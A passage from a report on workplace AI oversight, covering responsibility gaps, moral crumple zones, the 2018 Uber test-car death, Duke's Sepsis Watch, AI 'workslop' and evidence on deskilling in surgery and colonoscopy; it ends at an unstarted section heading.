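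Raees and Papangelis's review likewise found that explanations based on examples or features, and displays of the system's uncertainty, mostly had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Making people think before they saw the AI's answer did help. Since 20 of the 22 studies used novices, an employer of skilled inspectors has reason to test explanations on its own staff before paying for them.

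### Designs that slow acceptance

If people accept recommendations too quickly, designers can make this harder. The screen that withholds the label is one example, and Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two others.

A reflection machine shows the user questions about a recommendation, such as what else could explain the evidence or which facts the system may have missed. It gives no answer that the user could simply copy. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the recommendation. The reason may be a problem with the data ("the photograph is blurred") or evidence for a different conclusion ("this sling lifted twice its rated load last week"). Evidence for a different conclusion is more useful to a hurried inspector because it gives them something to check.

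These designs would help workers notice problems and give them more information, but they take time. Suppose a question takes ten seconds to answer. Asking it about all 1,000 slings would take less than three hours a month, but it would use a quarter of the forty seconds that the inspector at the second depot has for each sling. The inspector would probably answer without thinking or skip part of the physical check to make up the time. Asking only about the 50 slings with the worst photographs would take about eight minutes a month, but it would miss damage hidden in a clear photograph.

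Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reflection needs some spare time, that too many objections can overwhelm people, and that any compulsory exercise can become routine. They suggest varying the questions and adapting them to what the user writes, which might delay boredom but would take even more time. Their paper is philosophical and doesn't measure the effect of either design, so a depot that adopts one should compare the errors caught before and after.

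Many organisations slow workers down only when they disagree with a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that when operators must justify every departure from a recommendation, the system's answer becomes the standard and disagreement becomes risky. Matschak and colleagues suggest that users should instead have to justify giving up their own first judgement for the AI's. A depot could ask inspectors for a one-line reason whether they agree or disagree, or ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions. Disagreeing would then take no more effort than agreeing, and the second depot could stop requiring a signature.

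### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments allow an algorithm to inform serious decisions only if a person oversees it. Green examined 41 laws, policies and related documents that take this approach, and argues that requiring oversight can protect bad systems from criticism. Although the article is about government, Green says much of the analysis applies elsewhere. Employers make the same promise when they say a human will check every output.

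The argument's first premise is that institutions use human oversight to make imperfect systems acceptable. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and advised staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County defended its own tool partly by pointing to workers' discretion. This premise is hard to dispute. But several of the policies also require tests of accuracy and fairness, so oversight is rarely the only safeguard.

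Green then argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. When US judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they are harsher when the defendant is Black. Giving people the authority to override a tool isn't enough to ensure that they use it well.

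The obvious objection to Green is the case of the Allegheny screeners, which shows that people can catch some errors when they have independent information, time and experience. Green gives this case only half a sentence. The paper accepts that better design might improve oversight and calls it an open question by how much, but shares Bainbridge's doubt that people can check a system that outperforms them, even with training. The evidence doesn't justify assuming either that oversight works or that it never can.

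Green also argues that oversight legitimizes faulty systems, and so helps them into use, when it reassures people without protecting them. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose unless it can change decisions, and that it must be good enough to justify any changes it makes. Green would improve or stop using any system that needs frequent overrides.

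One answer is that Green shows institutions citing oversight as a reason to adopt AI systems, but they might have adopted them without any human check. Another is that even a system good enough to buy can break. Nobody in Allegheny planned for corrupted inputs, and a rule against buying poor software would not have caught them. A human check is worth having for such unexpected failures, even if it doesn't excuse known weaknesses.

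Green also argues that oversight moves blame from the people who chose the system to the person using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen the software.

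Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. Green doesn't conclude that the human should be removed. A private depot has no voters to consult, but before buying the software it can run the test with planted slings at the intended speed, both with and without the labels. If workers can't catch the system's errors in the trial, the depot shouldn't list their check as a risk control.

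Even perfect oversight would not fix some faults, because they come from the system's purpose. If an overseer corrected every mistake in the second depot's hourly scores, the scores would still penalise inspectors for taking time over their inspections.

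## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose a damaged sling leaves the second depot with the label "fit", then tears and drops a steel beam on one of the crane crew. Head office asks who was responsible, a question that could mean any of four things.

- Who caused it? A cause is anything without which the beam would not have fallen. The wrong label is one, and so are the inspector's decision to pass the sling and the manager's decision to allow forty seconds.
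- Who had a duty to prevent it? A duty comes from a job or from the law, and it exists before anything goes wrong.
- Who gets the blame? Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong, and people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it.
- Who is legally liable? A court can make a liable person or company pay compensation, or punish them. In many countries, an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if nobody at head office did anything wrong.

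Introducing an AI system can shift control, duty, blame or cost without shifting the others. When the depot bought the software, the label began to determine what happened to most slings, but the inspector's job description still includes a duty to check every one. If head office names the supervisor "AI safety lead", the supervisor takes on a duty but still sees only the disputed slings. If inspectors have to tick "I have checked this sling" on the screen, more of the blame will fall on them because the tick can be used as evidence against them, though they have no more time to check than before. A contract can also move the cost of an accident from the vendor to the depot while the vendor keeps control of the threshold.

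### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible. He started from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The user of an ordinary machine can learn from its operating manual how it will behave, so control passes from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

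A machine that keeps learning while people use it fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer's program worked as intended, but the manufacturer could not predict what it would learn in that building. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept harms that nobody can justly answer for.

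Matthias considers a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He rejects having an expert verify each output as a way to close the responsibility gap, because nobody would need the system if an expert were there to check it. This argument doesn't apply to the second depot, which has an expert at the bench but gives that expert too little time to check the outputs.

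The argument also applies only to particular acts of a machine, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. It works best for machines that change after delivery. If the sling system changes only when the vendor installs an update, the vendor can test each version and the depot can ask for the results. The depot can then know that the system misses one in 20 damaged slings, even though nobody can predict which ones. A manager who knows this and still allows only forty seconds can't claim to have been unaware of the risk.

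### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into at least four problems. The examples here are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | The inspector had forty seconds, the manager had never heard of the threshold, and the vendor had never seen the depot |
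| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | The inspector can tell the crane crew only that the screen said "fit" |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A safety regulator uses a private firm's software to choose which depots to visit, and can't say why it skipped this one |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | The buyer compares systems on cost and assumes that safety is the vendor's concern |

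An assessor can do most about active responsibility, because it concerns what people do before an accident, whereas the other three concern explanations and blame afterwards.

Each of the gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has a reasonable excuse. AI adds more contributors, such as the firms that supply the data, and makes the result harder to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation, and frustration may lead people to look for a scapegoat.

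Some philosophers think a culpability gap can be harmless. Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if engineers made the risk as low as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but reply that people have largely settled what reasonable care means for bridges and are still arguing about what it means for AI. A depot can settle some of this locally by writing down, before it uses the system, what check each sling needs and how many misses would make the depot stop using it.

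The concept of a responsibility gap is still disputed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes two narrower concepts: "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

### The nearest person takes the blame

Where responsibility is unclear, somebody may still get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

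In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they did so because they had the wrong information.

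Rules can also determine in advance who will get the blame. Elish's other main case is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilots then lose control, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilots are left to blame. An employer does something similar by requiring a person to check every output. Whenever a wrong output causes harm, somebody has either skipped the check or done it badly, even if the job was impossible to do well.

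Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software. Elish notes that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. This suggests that an employer's incident procedure should preserve the system's logs and records of the day's targets and staffing before anyone names a culprit.

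Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often people are blamed for outcomes they had little control over. The idea also doesn't specify how little control a person must have had for the blame to be unfair.

### Does the organisation always answer?

A lawyer might object that there is no gap, because a company remains answerable for whatever its software does. In the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), an employer can't delegate to a technology vendor its duty to protect employees from recognised hazards. The depot would therefore still have that duty even though the software had passed the sling.

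The objection is a strong answer on liability. But a company can be liable even if nobody inside it had the means to catch the sling, and even if the people who set the pace are not blamed. A 2018 death in Arizona is a harder case for the objection.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

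The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to oversee the system. Safety drivers had to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person. Uber said the new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez had started training for the recording job and switched to working alone that October. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining person more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted a danger, or whose presence might have reminded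 the driver to keep watching.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, so an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view | Looking down |
| 2 | Reaches the last point at which full braking would stop it in time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
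| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of Herzberg's movements each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only lessen a collision, not prevent it. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking while the software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

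Vasquez is not an easy example of a moral crumple zone. She had a clear view and a working brake, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and that she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Either way, she had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island.

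But Uber had given her a task that people do badly. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB points out that people watch less carefully when a system rarely fails. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention can't excuse someone who was looking at a phone from the start, but it does mean Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching.

Uber also had evidence that its drivers broke its ban on phones. Each car had a camera facing the driver, and although managers rarely looked at the recordings, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked a recording of Vasquez. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It gave safety duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

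The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against inattention as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, but a reader who sees only the probable cause could easily think it had blamed Vasquez.

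Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). In a March 2019 letter, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company and, as Jones Day (2019) notes, gave no reasons. The prosecutor also recommended in the letter that police investigate Vasquez further, according to *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Newsday reports that the prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

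The objection that organisations remain answerable is therefore only partly right. Uber settled with the family, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The prosecutor didn't explain why Uber wasn't charged, so the case doesn't show that a company in its position can't be held criminally liable.

Matthias's argument doesn't fit the case well either, because nobody needed to predict what a learning machine would do. Uber trained its drivers to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, but its software didn't account for them. That weakness was foreseeable, and Uber could have guarded against it. The problem was that the company had the most power to prevent the death, while one employee faced the heaviest legal consequences. Before Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that send an alert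 when a driver looks away for several seconds, left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph.

### Whom workers blame

Workers may judge such cases differently from prosecutors. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US supplier of safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) describes an experiment within the survey. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake and were randomly assigned to learn that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it without review.

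When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56 per cent blamed the company's leaders or its safety department (28 per cent each), and only 9 per cent blamed the employee who had handled the document. The share blaming leaders or the safety department was 49 per cent for the human-written procedure and 39 per cent for the reviewed AI draft.

If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 171 people. Chance could easily explain the difference between 56 and 49 per cent, but not the one between 56 and 39. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people blame the company more when nobody has reviewed an AI draft, but not that they blame it more for using AI than for using a human writer. People may blame the company less for reviewed drafts because they credit it with taking care, or because they blame the reviewer instead. If they blame the reviewer, someone with forty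 procedures to approve before lunch is in much the same position as the inspector at the second depot.

These opinions suggest that employees won't readily accept "the AI got it wrong" as an excuse from their employer. But the accident was imaginary, and the company that collected the opinions sells safety products. The opinions also don't refute Elish, who describes how the press and officials react to real accidents.

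The rest of the survey suggests that many companies haven't decided who is responsible. Only 18 per cent of respondents said that their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. Among company leaders, 74 per cent said that someone independently reviews AI drafts, but only 23 per cent of safety professionals agreed. The two groups may work for different companies, so both could be right, but leaders may also be describing work as imagined. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* illustrates the danger with a procedure that left out the compressed air stored in a machine. Maintenance staff had not reviewed the procedure, and nobody had confirmed that workers could apply it at the machine.

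### A test for each duty

To find mismatches before an accident, the assessor can list every duty that is meant to keep the work safe and ask whether its holder has the information, time and authority to fulfil it. At the second depot, the answers look like this:

| Duty | Holder | Information? | Time? | Authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find damage in each sling | Inspector | Yes, the sling is on the bench | No, forty seconds for a two-minute check | Only with a signature |
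| Refuse a damaged sling | Crane crew | Only if the damage is obvious | A quick look before the lift | Yes |
| Spot patterns in the system's misses | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Set a workable pace | Depot manager | No, sees only hourly scores | Yes | Yes |
| Choose a suitable system | Head office | In part: has the vendor's tests, but hasn't seen the bench | Yes | Yes |

Where an answer is "no", the employer can supply what is missing or give the duty to someone who already has it. If the depot won't allow two minutes to check each sling, the manager should answer for any defective slings that pass. Adding a tick box or reminding the inspector of their responsibilities would not change any of the answers in the table. The manager's "no" is the easiest to change, because the assessor can report that an adequate check takes two minutes. The manager would then have the information, time and authority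 to set a workable pace, and should be held responsible if the old one stays in place.

Vasquez would have passed this test on paper, with a clear view of the road, two to four seconds to react and full authority to brake. The assessor must therefore also ask whether an ordinary person could keep up the task for a whole shift. This is a question of capacity, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart counted among the senses of responsibility. To judge this capacity, the assessor must observe the work or, with the drivers' knowledge, sample the recordings.

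Uber's managers would also have passed, because they had the camera footage, the authority to put a second person back in the car, and about five months to do it.

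## Changes in working relationships and skills

When Uber put one person in each test car instead of two, its safety drivers no longer had a colleague with them. AI systems can also change who talks to whom at work, who depends on whom and who teaches whom, often without anyone planning it. An assessor can look for such changes in five relationships.

| Relationship | How an AI system can change it | What an assessor might observe |
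|---|---|---|
| Worker and supervisor | Software assigns or scores the work, so the two have less to discuss | The supervisor reads out scores but can't explain them |
| Colleagues | One person saves time with AI, and another spends time repairing the result | People quietly rewrite what a colleague sent them |
| Professions of unequal rank | A junior worker has to deliver the system's warnings to a senior one | Junior staff delay, soften or bundle their calls |
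| Experienced worker and novice | The expert no longer needs a helper, or the software does the tasks that novices used to learn on | Novices watch more than they do |
| Worker and client | Software deals with the easy requests | A larger share of the clients who reach a person are already angry |

### Tax inspectors who work from a list

French tax officials who used to look for fraud themselves now have to keep to lists compiled by AI. Dreyfus (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle*, a set of articles for the magazine Santé & Travail, cites a book by the union Solidaires Finances publiques, which reports that these officials feel they have lost technical skill, expertise and a sense of purpose.

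An inspector who chooses which file to open must have a suspicion, may have to defend it to a supervisor, and later learns whether it was right. An inspector who works from a list can open a file without suspecting anything. The supervisor, who might once have asked why a case looked odd, may now ask only how far down the list the inspector has got. Both lose practice at judging cases, and a new inspector has fewer conversations about why a case looks odd to learn from.

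The account comes from a union with a position to defend, and it doesn't show whether inspectors now find more fraud or less. The lists may well include cases that no inspector would have suspected. An assessor could find out whether inspectors are allowed to add their own cases and whether anyone tells them why the software chose a file. If neither is the case, a manager could set aside some hours a week for inspectors to follow their own leads, and compare the results with those from the lists.

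### Sepsis Watch

The best-documented case of an AI system changing relations between professions comes from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina and involves sepsis. In sepsis, an infection sets off inflammation throughout the body, which can shut down the organs. Early treatment can save the patient, but the symptoms are easy to mistake for something else.

In October 2015, clinicians at Duke proposed a project to detect sepsis earlier. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that only 51 per cent of the emergency department's sepsis patients were getting antibiotics and two recommended tests within three hours. Previous automatic alerts had tired staff out without improving results.

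The new system, Sepsis Watch, recalculated each emergency patient's risk every hour. The emergency doctors already had too many alerts, so the project team decided to send the warnings to a rapid response nurse instead, whose job was to help with deteriorating patients all over the hospital. The nurse would watch the scores on a tablet and phone the senior emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk of it. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk.

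These nurses and doctors had rarely dealt with each other, and a nurse phoning a senior doctor to raise a diagnosis reverses the usual chain of command. One nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?", Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*.

Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. The nurses' training covered the application, the diagnosis of sepsis and everyone's responsibilities, but the nurses had to work out for themselves how to get a busy senior doctor to listen. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Nurses described reading the patient's record first and mentioning a detail from it, so that the doctor wouldn't think it was a cold call. They also asked how the doctor was, discussed several patients in one call and avoided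 phoning just before a shift change.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) describe how a new system disrupted relations between nurses and doctors. The nurses mended these relations by managing differences in rank and the doctors' moods. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that it is often hidden and undervalued, although the system can't function without it.

Doctors asked why the system had flagged patients who looked well, and Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm", as she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Some doctors worried that a patient could sue them if they dismissed a warning that turned out to be right. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes a report that the effort took a toll on the nurses' well-being.

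The difference in rank also limited what the nurses could do with a warning. One told Sandhu and colleagues that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them." Some nurses waited for more information in the record before they felt confident enough to call, which used up part of the extra time the software had given them.

But nurses also took pride in the new role and enjoyed the detective work. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the ward. Doctors complained that the calls interrupted them, but said they were more likely to ignore an automatic alert. Cooperation improved over time, partly because Duke changed the procedure. Nurses no longer had to call if a doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and they could phone the bedside nurse directly about treatments that were due.

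Duke's staff had worked to build much of this cooperation. Sendak and colleagues estimated that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the professions. A hospital that bought similar software and skipped this work could not expect the same result.

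The case is good evidence of what the hidden work consisted of, but weaker evidence of how people felt about it, because Sandhu and colleagues' 15 interviewees were volunteers, and four of them, as well as several of the researchers, had helped to develop the system. The case provides no evidence that the system saved lives. Two years after the launch, Hao reported that staff believed deaths had fallen dramatically, but this was anecdotal, and Sendak and colleagues gave no clinical results.

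An assessor can reveal hidden coordination work by asking staff to log for a week whom they contacted because of the system, how many attempts it took and what happened next. If it takes ten minutes to read a record and reach the doctor about a warning, 21 patients a day take three and a half hours, and the rota should allow for that time. The assessor should also ask more junior staff what they do when they think a senior colleague is wrong.

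An AI system can also strengthen a junior worker's position. The nurses in the Thai eye clinics hoped the system's results would make doctors believe their readings. The Duke nurses had a harder task, because they had to vouch for a score to a doctor who was with the patient, though they couldn't explain the score and hadn't seen the patient themselves.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

Suppose the supervisor at the second depot asks a chatbot to write up a torn sling. The report takes five minutes instead of forty and is four fluent pages long, but it omits the sling's number and the weight of the load. The storekeeper then spends an hour on the phone finding out both. Overall, the depot has lost 25 minutes, but only the 35 minutes the supervisor saved are likely to be recorded.

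Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with, and about half thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability.

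These figures are based on recipients' estimates and their guesses about what a colleague had produced with AI. One of the organisations behind the survey, BetterUp, sells coaching to employers. The survey also has no comparable figure from before AI, when people already sent each other bad reports. The damage to trust is still plausible, since a recipient who spots one careless document has reason to check the next one from the same person.

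Ranganathan and Ye saw a milder version at the US technology company where product designers had begun writing code with AI. Engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' code and coaching them, often in response to informal requests. Some of this probably helped cooperation, because designers and engineers had more to talk about. But it added to the engineers' work, and informal requests are hard to refuse and may not appear in workload plans.

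An assessor can find the extra work that AI-assisted documents create for recipients by following three or four documents from their producer to their last user and asking each recipient what they had to fix. Asking only the senders would make the tool look better than it is. A useful rule is that whoever sends AI-assisted work must state what they have checked, because the sender can usually check it more easily than the recipient can.

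### Less contact with other people

Dreyfus quotes Henri Bastos of Anses, the French health and safety agency, on food couriers who take their instructions from an algorithm. Bastos says they have no person to turn to if something goes wrong with a customer or on the road, which adds to their isolation.

Workers can also lose contact with colleagues when paperwork is eliminated. An environmental services group in France planned to digitise the forms that its maintenance technicians filled in on site and brought back to the office, which would spare them a tedious chore and let them do more jobs a day. A consultant quoted by Dreyfus expected the technicians to become more isolated because they would see less of their teams. This was a forecast, but an assessor can test it by listing each time the old process brought people together and asking what else happened there. For example, a technician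 who came in to drop off a form may also have warned a colleague about a faulty valve.

AI can leave workers who deal with the public with a larger share of difficult clients. Dreyfus describes customer advisers who handled only complex and confrontational cases once AI had taken the simple ones. Suppose that 6 of every 40 enquiries come from angry clients, and software takes over 25 of the calm ones. Angry clients then account for 6 of the remaining 15 enquiries, so an adviser who still handles 40 a day will face 16 angry clients instead of 6. Some clients may also be angry because the software has already failed to resolve their enquiry.

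Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) notes that flawed systems can frustrate clients and lead to harmful behaviour towards staff, but that automation can also reduce workers' exposure to such risks. It adds that digital technology can increase social interaction for people whose work is already remote. The guidance doesn't estimate how common these outcomes are. For a lone technician, much may depend on whether a new device connects them to a colleague or only to a chatbot.

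### How novices lose their place

Experienced workers often teach novices because they need the novices' help. In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon needs other people's hands in the patient, so a trainee learns by doing a little more with each operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console. According to MIT Technology Review's *Robot surgeons are stealing training opportunities from young doctors*, this arrangement made many of the trainees' old tasks unnecessary.

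In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) compared open and robotic surgery over two years at five sites, and interviewed people about how surgeons learn at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. The approved way of learning worked well in open surgery but not in robotic surgery, where trainees had a very limited role. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that these trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

Some trainees became skilled anyway through what Beane calls shadow learning, which nobody openly discussed, punished or forbade. One watched an hour-long video of a procedure perhaps 200 times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Videos have limits because they often showed operations in which nothing went wrong, which is why hospitals had published them. Simulators helped more, but trainees often had to run them on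 the real console when the operating room was empty.

Beane explained in Medical Xpress (2018) that senior surgeons gave more console time to trainees who could already operate well, so these trainees learned at the expense of their struggling peers. The successful trainees also specialised heavily in robotic surgery, although most were heading for jobs that needed general skills. A hospital that judged its training only by its best trainees would have thought it was working.

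These robots made no decisions, so the study is evidence about what happens when an expert no longer needs a helper, whatever the technology. An AI system can likewise take practice away from a junior lawyer who used to summarise documents, or from a new inspector who used to sort the slings. Hospitals have since tried to restore surgical trainees' practice. CU Anschutz's *Residents build robotic surgery skills* reports that surgical residents at the University of Colorado's medical campus trained in pairs on two robots lent for the training, and that one resident called it some of their "most uninterrupted time on the console".

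### Do experts get worse?

Experts may also lose skill when they rely on automation, as Bainbridge predicted. The most-discussed recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

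Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

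The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The patients differed somewhat, though adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. More seriously, the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good spell.

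The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with the AI switched on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload would also explain why the later rates were low both with and without the AI.

Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. If so, the doctors had lost attention more than skill, and might recover it quickly once they stopped expecting help.

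A later Norwegian trial fits that interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was completely removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Phase | Six experienced doctors | Seven less experienced doctors |
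|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After removal of AI | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. However, the trial counted growths by size without confirming that they were adenomas, so it isn't an exact replication of the Polish study. Neither study had a group that never used AI.

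*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in doctors' unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, though over three years they could have done so for reasons other than AI. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the same study found more large adenomas when working without AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. The study didn't assign patients at random, so this is unconfirmed, but it is a reason to measure more than the number of growths found.

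The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study. That result is a good reason to check how well people perform without AI, but it is not enough to assume that their performance will fall.

### When AI helps novices

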